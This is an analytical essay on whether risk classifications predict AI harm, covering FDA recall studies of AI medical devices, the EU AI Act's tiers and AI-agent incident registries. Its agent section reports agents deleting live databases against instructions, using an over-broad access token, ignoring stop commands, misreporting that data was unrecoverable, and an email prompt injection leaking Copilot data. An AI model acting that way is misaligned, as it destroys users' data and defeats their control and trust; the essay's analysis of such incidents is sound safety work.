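The best-known study of AI device recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 devices (6.3%), many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls.

| Manufacturer's stated cause | Recalls | Units |
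|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. But an estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year, so the early recalls were concentrated in a few devices.

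Lee and colleagues examined two possible predictors of recalls, clinical validation and type of company. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Both figures are adjusted for the other predictor, as well as for the device's specialty and whether the FDA cleared it before 2020.

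Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, a lift of 1.7 out of a possible 1.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. A simpler explanation is that public companies sell more copies of each device, so more hospitals can find its faults. Lee and colleagues knew how many units companies had recalled but not how many were in use, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

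A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Other researchers have found similar recall rates using different cut-off dates. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 40 of 691 devices (5.8%). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%).

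### A recall isn't an injury

A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one, as Chen, Teng and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025). A company that corrects small faults quickly may therefore have more recalls than one that ignores complaints.

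The faults also vary widely. Lin and colleagues' list includes a probe handle that might crack, a missing precautionary statement, and software that could flip an image and lead to a misdiagnosis. They mark only 4 of the 40 recalled devices as involving patient harm, and one of those four was recalled for scanner noise that could damage hearing. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls.

Many faults, such as a weak battery or a lock that stops a scanner from working, have nothing to do with AI. But Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers blamed software design for 42% of 162 AI device recalls, compared with 7% of recalls for other 510(k) devices. Another 23% of the AI recalls were still under investigation.

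Reports of adverse events seem to track harm more closely than recalls do, but they are also an imperfect measure. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports about 36 devices, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor that alone had 275 reports. Many of its reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

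Even a report of an injury may not show whether AI contributed to it. Surgeons use the TruDi system to track their instruments inside a patient's head. After its maker added AI, people reported that the system had shown the wrong location and patients had been injured, but the reports didn't identify AI as the cause, according to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026). Wider use or closer scrutiny could also explain the reports.

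### Software that doesn't count as a device

American law exempts some advisory software from device regulation altogether. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the CITI Program outline:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
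- It works with medical information, such as patient records and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of driving it.
- It lets the professional understand the reasons for its recommendation.

A program that reads X-rays therefore stays regulated, even if the radiologist is free to ignore it. Software that advises patients or their carers generally stays regulated too. The exemption is more precise than the label "advisory" because it requires that the advice go to a trained person who can check it.

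The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options could lose the exemption. A single answer makes automation bias more likely, but sometimes only one treatment is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives one recommendation in that situation, if it meets the other conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the agency has taken the same approach to certain prediction software and withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

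The FDA commissioner said the aim of the changes was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

Recall records can't show whether exempt software is safer, because it would have almost no recalls even if it were dangerous. Its makers don't have to follow the FDA's rules before or after release, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software doesn't appear on the list of authorised devices, and its makers, unlike device makers, don't have to report adverse events to the FDA.

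It may really be safer, since the conditions require much of what the Dutch benefits officials lacked, above all a reason for each recommendation. But displaying a reason doesn't ensure that a busy doctor reads it. Researchers could test whether it is safer by following programs that no longer face enforcement after the 2026 change and comparing them with similar regulated ones, using hospital records to measure errors, as Wong and colleagues did for Epic's sepsis model. Comparing FDA reports from before and after the change wouldn't work, because the change also removes the pressure to report.

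### Does testing predict more than function?

The most detailed later study is *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 903 devices that the FDA authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them. The published counts allow several features to be compared using the same measure of lift as before.

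| Feature | Share of devices | Share of recalled devices | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 77% | 70% | 0.9 |
| No clinical performance study, or no information about one | 44% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Software combined with hardware | 26% | 67% | 2.5 |

Medical specialty predicts little, at least for radiology. Haematology devices had a much higher recall rate (18%), but that was 3 devices out of 17. Hardware is the strongest of the three predictors, probably because physical parts give a device more ways to fail. But hardware is part of how a device is built, so it isn't a functional class.

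It is unclear whether testing predicts recalls. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.5% of the others, but the difference shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features. After that adjustment, devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall at any given time (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one.

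Ren and colleagues may have underestimated the value of testing because they adjusted for problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. Their model also shrank weak associations towards zero by design. Lee and colleagues' figure of 2.8 could be too high because they didn't adjust for hardware. If devices with hardware are less likely to have a clinical study, some of the apparent effect of testing is due to the hardware.

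Neither study shows that testing prevents recalls, because companies that pay for clinical studies may also write better software. A device can also count as "tested" after only limited testing. Most of the studies that Lin and colleagues could date used existing data, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found almost no evaluations of whether patients did better.

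Still, a regulator could use missing evidence to decide which devices to inspect. Inspecting the 398 devices with no reported clinical study would have covered 30 of the 43 recalled devices, compared with about 19 if the same number had been chosen at random. Choosing by FDA class would have been little better than random. Choosing by function might work better than either method, but Ren and colleagues list both intended function and risk class among the factors that researchers still need to examine. Rowe and colleagues have published functional labels for the devices, so researchers could now match those labels to the recall database.

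## Does sorting by purpose and sector do better?

The main alternative to sorting AI systems by function is to sort them by intended use, as the EU's AI Act does. Software that ranks people faces heavy legal obligations if it ranks job applicants and almost none if it ranks chess players, even if the calculations are identical. It isn't clear that this predicts harm better than sorting by function. The lift of the Act's high-risk tier could be anywhere from 1 (no information about harm) to about 5, depending on how many AI systems belong in it, and nobody has a good count.

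### How a system gets its tier

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, describes four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, apps that make fake nudes (since December 2026) | Bans them |
| High risk | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and registration |
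| Limited risk | Chatbots, image generators | Requires disclosure or marking |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Requires almost nothing |

An AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is to be a product that EU law already regulates, or to keep such a product safe, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is to have a use that is listed under one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Most AI systems in those areas fall outside the tier because only the listed uses count.

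A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse doesn't count, even if the provider could have foreseen it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) is meant to stop providers from exploiting this. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service won't change that if the company's advertising encourages them.

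The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Arendt's *AI Act* reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Same function, different tier

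Sorting by purpose separates systems that a functional taxonomy would group together. The first two pairs below come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini and the third from the European Commission. The last two are borderline cases from appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups.

| Function | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grading students | At a university | In a language app that awards no qualification |
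| Predicting crime | Who will be a victim | Where crime will happen |
| Scoring credit | For a person | For a company |
| Predicting equipment failure | Possibly, for wind turbines | Probably not, for factory machines |
| Planning shifts | Possibly, if based on employees' characteristics | Possibly not, if based on expected customer numbers |

These distinctions mostly match how serious the harm could be. A wrong grade can keep a university student from getting a degree but matters little in a language app. But the last row could leave Starbucks's scheduling tool, which used expected customer numbers, outside the high-risk tier even though it harmed baristas.

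### Why adding a person doesn't lower the tier

The draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier just by requiring a person to approve each output. Human oversight is one of the requirements for systems in that tier.

The record of advisory systems supports sorting by purpose and sector. Dutch officials made the final decisions in the childcare benefits scandal, and police officers decide whether to arrest someone after a facial recognition match. A scheme that sorts systems by who takes the final step would treat both as safer because a person makes the final decision. The AI Act would probably classify both as high-risk because its listed uses include assessing people's entitlement to benefits and identifying people from their faces.

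The Act might still not cover the systems behind the other two benefit scandals, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt. Both had a high-risk purpose, but the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system does this. MiDAS and Robodebt followed simple fixed rules, so they may not count as AI.

### The exemptions bring function back

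A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) of the Act if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves work that a person has finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and a person properly reviews the results before changing anything.
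- It prepares for an assessment, for example by showing a benefits officer the relevant laws.

These are functional classes, so the Act uses both approaches. It selects systems for scrutiny by purpose, then exempts some of them by function. The exempted systems are left out because they typically don't affect the outcome of a decision.

The guidelines divide systems differently from most functional schemes. Software that files visa documents into folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt, as long as it doesn't hide any documents. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it isn't performing a narrow procedural task, because the label may influence the officer. A system that gives an officer general information can count as preparatory, but one that recommends what to do in a particular case can't. Both systems are advisory, but it makes sense to treat them differently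 because people so often follow a computer's recommendation.

Two further rules limit the exemptions. A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. The Commission also assesses combined systems as one. A company can't split a hiring tool into separate parts that read CVs, score them and rank applicants, then claim an exemption for the part that reads. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

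Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, and meeting one of the conditions is enough. They don't have to show separately that the system is low-risk. The exemptions therefore rely on a prediction that systems meeting a condition will do little harm, and nobody has to test that prediction.

### A lift calculation on real data

The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts 26% of reported incidents in the high-risk tier and 5% in the prohibited one. Calculating each tier's lift also requires its share of all AI systems. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, looked at 628 start-ups and could classify 559, of which 142 (25.4%) were high-risk and none were prohibited. Earlier, in 2021, the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

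| Assumed high-risk share of all systems | Lift, using 26% of incidents | Lift, using the tracker's earlier 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 25.4% (German start-ups) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 15% (Commission's upper estimate) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 5% (Commission's lower estimate) | 5.2 | 7.0 |

If the start-ups are typical of all AI systems, the high-risk tier is almost useless for predicting where incidents happen. If the Commission's lower estimate is right, the tier's share of incidents is about five times its share of systems, which would make it very useful to an inspector. The last column uses an earlier version of the tracker, which also put only 3% of incidents in the prohibited tier. The gap between the two columns is a reason to distrust small differences in lift.

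The prohibited tier appears to predict harm better, but partly because of how it is defined. If one system in 200 were prohibited, 5% of incidents would give that tier a lift of 10. But the Act bans some practices partly because of the harm they do. The Commission's list includes "harmful" manipulation, for example, so the tier is bound to contain harmful incidents. The start-up study may also have missed prohibited systems, since it relied on websites and product descriptions, and few companies would advertise an illegal product.

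### Start-ups aren't applications

The two estimates of the high-risk share may conflict less than they seem to. The appliedAI Institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% doesn't apply to German start-ups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies and classified each by its riskiest product use. A start-up that sold a harmless document summariser and a high-risk medical system counted once, as high-risk.

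The institute found 2,451 uses among the 628 start-ups, or about 3.9 each. If the 559 classified start-ups also averaged 3.9 uses, and each high-risk one had only one high-risk use, then 142 of about 2,180 uses would be high-risk, or 6.5%, which is within the Commission's range. The lift would then be 4 instead of 1. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that counting start-ups instead of uses could alone account for most of the gap.

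The institute also didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemptions, because the Commission hadn't yet explained them. Applying them would move some start-ups out of the high-risk tier, which would raise the tier's lift.

The 69 start-ups that the institute couldn't classify matter less. If all of them were high-risk, the tier's share would be 33.6% and its lift 0.8. If none were, the share would be 22.6% and the lift 1.2. They also suggest that a purpose can be as hard to determine as an autonomy level. One start-up sold motion tracking to sports organisations and clinics, and reviewers couldn't tell whether it could also identify people. Another sold battery analytics, and its tier depended on whether the software performed a safety function.

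### Errors in the incident labels

Other problems could mean the true lift is lower. A language model assigns the tracker's tiers, and such models seem to place systems in too high a tier. In the start-up study, five language models voted on each classification and put 197 of the 559 start-ups (35%) in the high-risk tier. Two human reviewers then cut that to 142. In the benchmark by Davvetas and colleagues, Mistral Small also placed systems too high.

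If the tracker's model overstated risk to the same degree, the true high-risk share of incidents would be about 19%, and the lift relative to the start-up figure would fall to 0.7. The MIT initiative says its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is only partly reassuring, because the two experts in its pilot agreed only moderately on the tiers.

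The tracker's model also classifies systems after something has gone wrong. If a manager used an ordinary chatbot to reject job applicants, the incident report would describe a hiring system, but the appliedAI Institute would have seen only the chatbot's website. The lift calculation therefore compares incidents, which are sorted largely by how people used a system, against systems that are sorted by what companies said they were for.

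The incidents and the start-ups also come from different populations. The incidents come from around the world and often involve governments or large companies. The start-ups are all German and mostly founded within the past ten years, and they joined the institute's list by applying or being nominated. The list excludes the companies behind the most popular chatbots and the public agencies behind the benefits scandals.

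Nobody can confidently estimate the net effect of these errors. Counting companies and ignoring exemptions probably bias the lift of 1 downward, while over-labelling incidents biases it upward. The high-risk tier may be moderately informative, but the case for a lift of 5 rests on a forecast made before ChatGPT existed.

### Misuse falls outside intended purpose

Sorting by intended purpose also leaves out deliberate misuse, which is common in the tracker. A tool for making realistic speech doesn't become high-risk under the Act when fraudsters use it, because fraud isn't its intended purpose. The provider must mark the speech as artificial, but the Act otherwise treats the tool much like one that nobody misuses.

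In the start-up study, generative AI companies were less likely than others to be high-risk, although image, voice and video generators account for around half of the tracker's incidents. Of the 111 generative AI start-ups, 14 (12.6%) were high-risk, compared with about 29% of the rest. Another 66 had only transparency duties.

This may hide a better result for other kinds of AI. If half of all incidents involved these generators and none of those were in the high-risk tier, the tier would contain 52% of the remaining incidents. Its share of the other start-ups is 29%, so the lift would be 1.8. The real figure is probably lower, because some incidents with generators will have been labelled high-risk. But the estimate suggests that purpose predicts incidents better for systems that assess people or control equipment than for tools that can make almost any picture or sound.

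When using apps to make fake nudes became common, lawmakers defined that purpose narrowly enough to ban the apps without banning image generators. The Act also requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, but both approaches depend on somebody noticing the harm first.

### Rights, severity and harms that go unrecorded

A defender of the Act could say that the high-risk tier should be judged by the severity of harm rather than the number of incidents. The Commission describes the tier as covering serious risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it might contain the worst harm without containing the most incidents. If it had 26% of incidents but 60% of deaths, for example, its lift for deaths would be 2.4 even with the start-up figure as the denominator.

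That could be checked, at least roughly, with the MIT tracker's charts, which can filter incidents by severity and sort them by tier. But the initiative's written findings don't include the severity of harm in each tier, so this part of the defence remains untested. The severity ratings are also shaky, because the experts in the initiative's pilot agreed little on them.

The argument about rights is stronger. The Commission notes that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a hiring or benefits system has treated someone unfairly. Incident databases miss this kind of harm for the same reason. If biased hiring tools seldom make the news, the high-risk tier's share of recorded incidents is too low, and so is its lift. But someone could use this argument to explain away any disappointing figure. To support it, researchers would have to test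 samples of hiring tools and lower-tier systems for hidden errors and show that the hiring tools do more harm.

The tiers also assign duties that don't depend on predicting harm. From December 2027, certain organisations must assess how a listed high-risk system would affect people's rights before they start using it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Someone refused a benefit arguably deserves that protection even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

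Such duties cost much more than labeling a synthetic picture. A 2021 study for the Commission, which the appliedAI Institute cites, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. At that price, it matters whether the systems in the tier are more dangerous than those outside it.

### A better test from 2027

The high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Incidents recorded before those dates can serve as a baseline because these duties can't have reduced them, although other laws may have.

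Providers will then have to register their high-risk systems in a public EU database, which should give researchers a much better count. The count will still be incomplete, because many older systems will be exempt from the new duties unless their designs change significantly. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also reports that a 2026 amendment stops the Act from applying directly to machinery.

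The draft guidelines also provide for registering systems that claim an Article 6(3) exemption. Researchers could therefore compare hiring systems that score applicants with those that only organise CVs. Both groups would have the same broad purpose, so a difference in harm would be evidence that function helps predict harm even when purpose is known.

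## Do autonomy levels predict harm by AI agents?

Autonomy levels ought to be most useful for AI agents, which can delete files, spend money and send messages while nobody is watching. One set of figures, from the Agent Incident Registry, seems to confirm this. Somebody suffered harm in 8% of its records about AI assistants and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems.

Most of that gap comes from how the cases became public, and nobody has the usage data to calculate a rate of harm. There is better evidence that autonomy changes the nature of failures, especially how much time people have to stop them.

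### What the registry contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Many describe a weakness rather than an accident. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. This weakness is in the registry, but it doesn't count as realized harm because there is no evidence that any customer lost anything.

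The autonomy label describes the most independent action the system took during the event, whatever the product's marketing says.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Responds to a user and has no continuing task of its own | Copilot and the email |
| Approval-gated copilot | Needs explicit confirmation for a consequential action or a connection to a tool | |
| Semi-autonomous | Takes several consequential steps without approval, within a task the user delegated | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database |
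| Fully autonomous | Keeps acting with no person checking at the time | Remoteli's bot, which chose and published its own posts |

Labelling the event makes sense for studying how agents fail, but makes the registry a weak test of whether autonomy levels predict harm. An agent that normally asks permission could count as semi-autonomous because of the one occasion when it didn't, and nobody could have assigned that label beforehand. The labels' reliability is also unknown. One person made or settled them all, and a second person checked them with the original answers visible, so there are no independent ratings from which to calculate kappa.

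Kumar and colleagues disclose a commercial interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, so it may gain customers if agents look dangerous. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the AI-security firm that hosts the registry. But Kumar and colleagues argue against the most alarming reading of their own numbers.

### Where the 54% comes from

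The percentages cover 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Each case became public as an attack or attempted attack "in the wild", a safety failure in which the system went wrong without an attacker, a responsible disclosure of a weakness in a released product, or a research demonstration that an attack or failure is possible.

The table gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total in each group.

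| How it became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

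Harm occurred in 78 of the 94 attacks and safety failures, but in only 3 of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations. The share of records with harm at each autonomy level therefore depends mainly on the level's mix of cases. Attacks and safety failures make up 8% of the assistant records and 56% of the fully autonomous ones, and these percentages are almost the same as the shares of records with harm.

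Researchers could change these figures by reporting more or fewer weaknesses, even if the systems stayed the same. Without the 57 reports of weaknesses in assistants, 6 of the remaining 26 records would involve harm, or 23% instead of 8%. One security-research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm.

The public website for Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* lets visitors filter records by autonomy and realized harm. Someone who used only those two filters would see the alarming pattern but not the reason for it.

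### Giving every level the same mix of cases

One way to correct for this is to recalculate each level's harm share as if all the levels had the same mix of cases. Across the 336 records, 16.7% are attacks in the wild, 11.3% are safety failures, 48.8% are responsible disclosures and 23.2% are research demonstrations. For fully autonomous systems, the calculation is:

16.7% × 17/17 + 11.3% × 13/16 + 48.8% × 1/20 + 23.2% × 1/6 = 32%

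| Level | Original share | Reweighted, 336 records | Reweighted, all 487 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 32% | 45% |

The third column is a new calculation from Kumar and colleagues' published counts. The last column is their own calculation, which also includes non-generative systems and cases in which someone attacked the AI or acted on its output. Its percentages are higher because attacks and safety failures make up 41% of the whole registry, compared with 28% of the 336 records.

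Reweighting shrinks the difference between the highest and lowest levels from more than sixfold to about 1.5-fold in the 336 records, and to 1.3-fold in the full registry. The shares also no longer rise steadily with autonomy, because semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share.

Even these smaller differences are unreliable because some of the groups are tiny. The 28% for approval-gated copilots depends on one attack and one safety failure. If the attack had done no harm, the figure would be 11%. Two records account for about 6 points of the 10-percentage-point gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. One is a research demonstration that ran attacker-controlled code on the computers of 16 people who hadn't consented.

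Reweighting could also hide a real effect. If greater autonomy makes a weakness more likely to lead to an attack or accident, then autonomy partly determines the mix of cases, and correcting for the mix removes some of the effect we want to measure. Kumar and colleagues don't treat their version as a causal estimate.

One comparison in the table suggests that autonomy matters. All 17 attacks on fully autonomous systems in the wild caused harm, compared with 24 of 35 on semi-autonomous ones. But safety failures caused harm slightly less often in fully autonomous systems (13 of 16) than in semi-autonomous ones (16 of 17), and people seldom report attacks that a system's defences stopped. I wouldn't base a policy on the difference in attacks.

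### When a person acted on the output

The registry also includes 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Harm occurred in 31 of them (86%), compared with 33% of all the records in which the agent acted. Taken at face value, these rates would imply that advice from AI systems is more dangerous than fully autonomous systems, for which the rate is 54%.

That conclusion would be just as weak, because cases of people following bad advice probably become public mostly because somebody got hurt, whereas security researchers publish many weaknesses in agents before anyone exploits them. The 31 cases do show that harm often reaches people through a human decision. A registry that covered only agents' own actions would have missed these cases.

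### What changes when agents do more alone

Wang and colleagues put 453 of their 695 incidents in the low-autonomy band and the other 242 in the high-autonomy band. They also labeled the incidents using 12 "failure modes", which describe what went wrong between people and the agent. An incident could have several.

All 12 modes appeared in both bands, but some were much more common in one than in the other. The table shows seven of them.

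| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | High-autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| The agent uses permission given for one purpose for something else | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 35% |
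| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 18% |
| The user becomes unhealthily dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 | 9% |
| All incidents | 453 | 242 | 35% |

These counts aren't rates, but they can suggest which kinds of failure are more common at each autonomy level, as long as the press doesn't favour particular combinations of failure and autonomy level. People had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

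The definitions explain part of this difference, however, because people in the high-autonomy incidents weren't taking part in each step and so had less chance to intervene. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some differences between the bands may be due to the age of the products.

The finding that every mode appears in both bands is weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues developed the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. A collection of mostly autonomous-agent incidents might have produced different modes.

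Still, individual cases show how the same failure can have different consequences in a chatbot and an agent. If a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can ignore its useless answer, but an agent may already have changed something by the time the user finds out, and the change may affect other people. One agent exploring a gym's booking system for its user removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put that person back. While fixing a bug, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

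People may also struggle to stop an agent once it has started. An agent built with the software OpenClaw began deleting the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, and kept deleting them after she sent stop commands from her phone. It had irreversibly deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

Low-autonomy failures aren't necessarily milder than high-autonomy ones. The low band includes deaths by suicide after people became attached to companion chatbots, and the chatbots didn't need any power to act for this to happen. Regulators who ranked the two bands by their worst outcomes would have no good reason to rank the low band below the high one.

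### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company founder named Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it not to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database wouldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

Lemkin's ban was only an instruction, and the agent was still able to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company responded by automatically separating the databases used for development from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and began developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the live code.

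In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

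The data was later restored. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) is an account from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. The agent used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's servers, which carried it out immediately. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

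Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reports that the company restored the data, apparently in full.

Railway's added delay didn't make the agent less autonomous, but it let customers undo the same mistake. The damage also depended on the token's permissions, since a token limited to the test environment might have prevented the deletion. The agent's autonomy level doesn't reflect the delay or the token's permissions.

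Wang and colleagues report that Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing temporary files for one project, deleted everything on a section of the user's hard drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. Antigravity and the PocketOS agent are both in the high-autonomy band, but Railway was able to restore the PocketOS data.

### Is there a denominator for agents?

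The closest thing to mileage data for agents, a measure of how much they are used, comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call.

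About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic checked some of the classifications and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

These figures can't be combined with the incident records to calculate a rate of harm. The study covers one company's models and doesn't record whether an action hurt anyone. Wang and colleagues' incidents include chatbots and go back to 2016. Their high-autonomy band also includes agents whose users approve each proposal, which Anthropic would count as having a person involved.

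Even with better data, it would be hard to choose a unit for comparing harm rates. Suppose a supervised agent makes 10 tool calls per session and an unsupervised one makes 100, and each causes harm in one session out of 10,000. Their harm rates per session are the same, but the unsupervised agent's rate per tool call is one-tenth of the supervised agent's.

Counting only irreversible actions might be better, because reading a file can't wipe a database. Anthropic's sample would contain about 8,000 such actions. But the PocketOS case shows that they are hard to identify, because the same deletion was reversible when made through Railway's website but not when made through a direct command. A record of the tool call might not include the information a model would need to distinguish the two.

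Anthropic also asked Claude to score the autonomy and risk of each action from 1 to 10, and then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions:

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
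| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk. The scores show that autonomy and stakes can vary separately. An agent that sends reminders by itself would rank higher on any autonomy scale than one that retrieves medical records, although a mistake with the records would probably be worse. But the risk scores are Claude's judgements of what could go wrong, so they can't show that highly autonomous agents do less harm. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest groups, such as those that involved stealing access keys, were security tests rather than real attacks.

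### Approval and supervision aren't the same

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's data, newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.) Some experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when needed, so people don't necessarily lose control when they stop approving each action.

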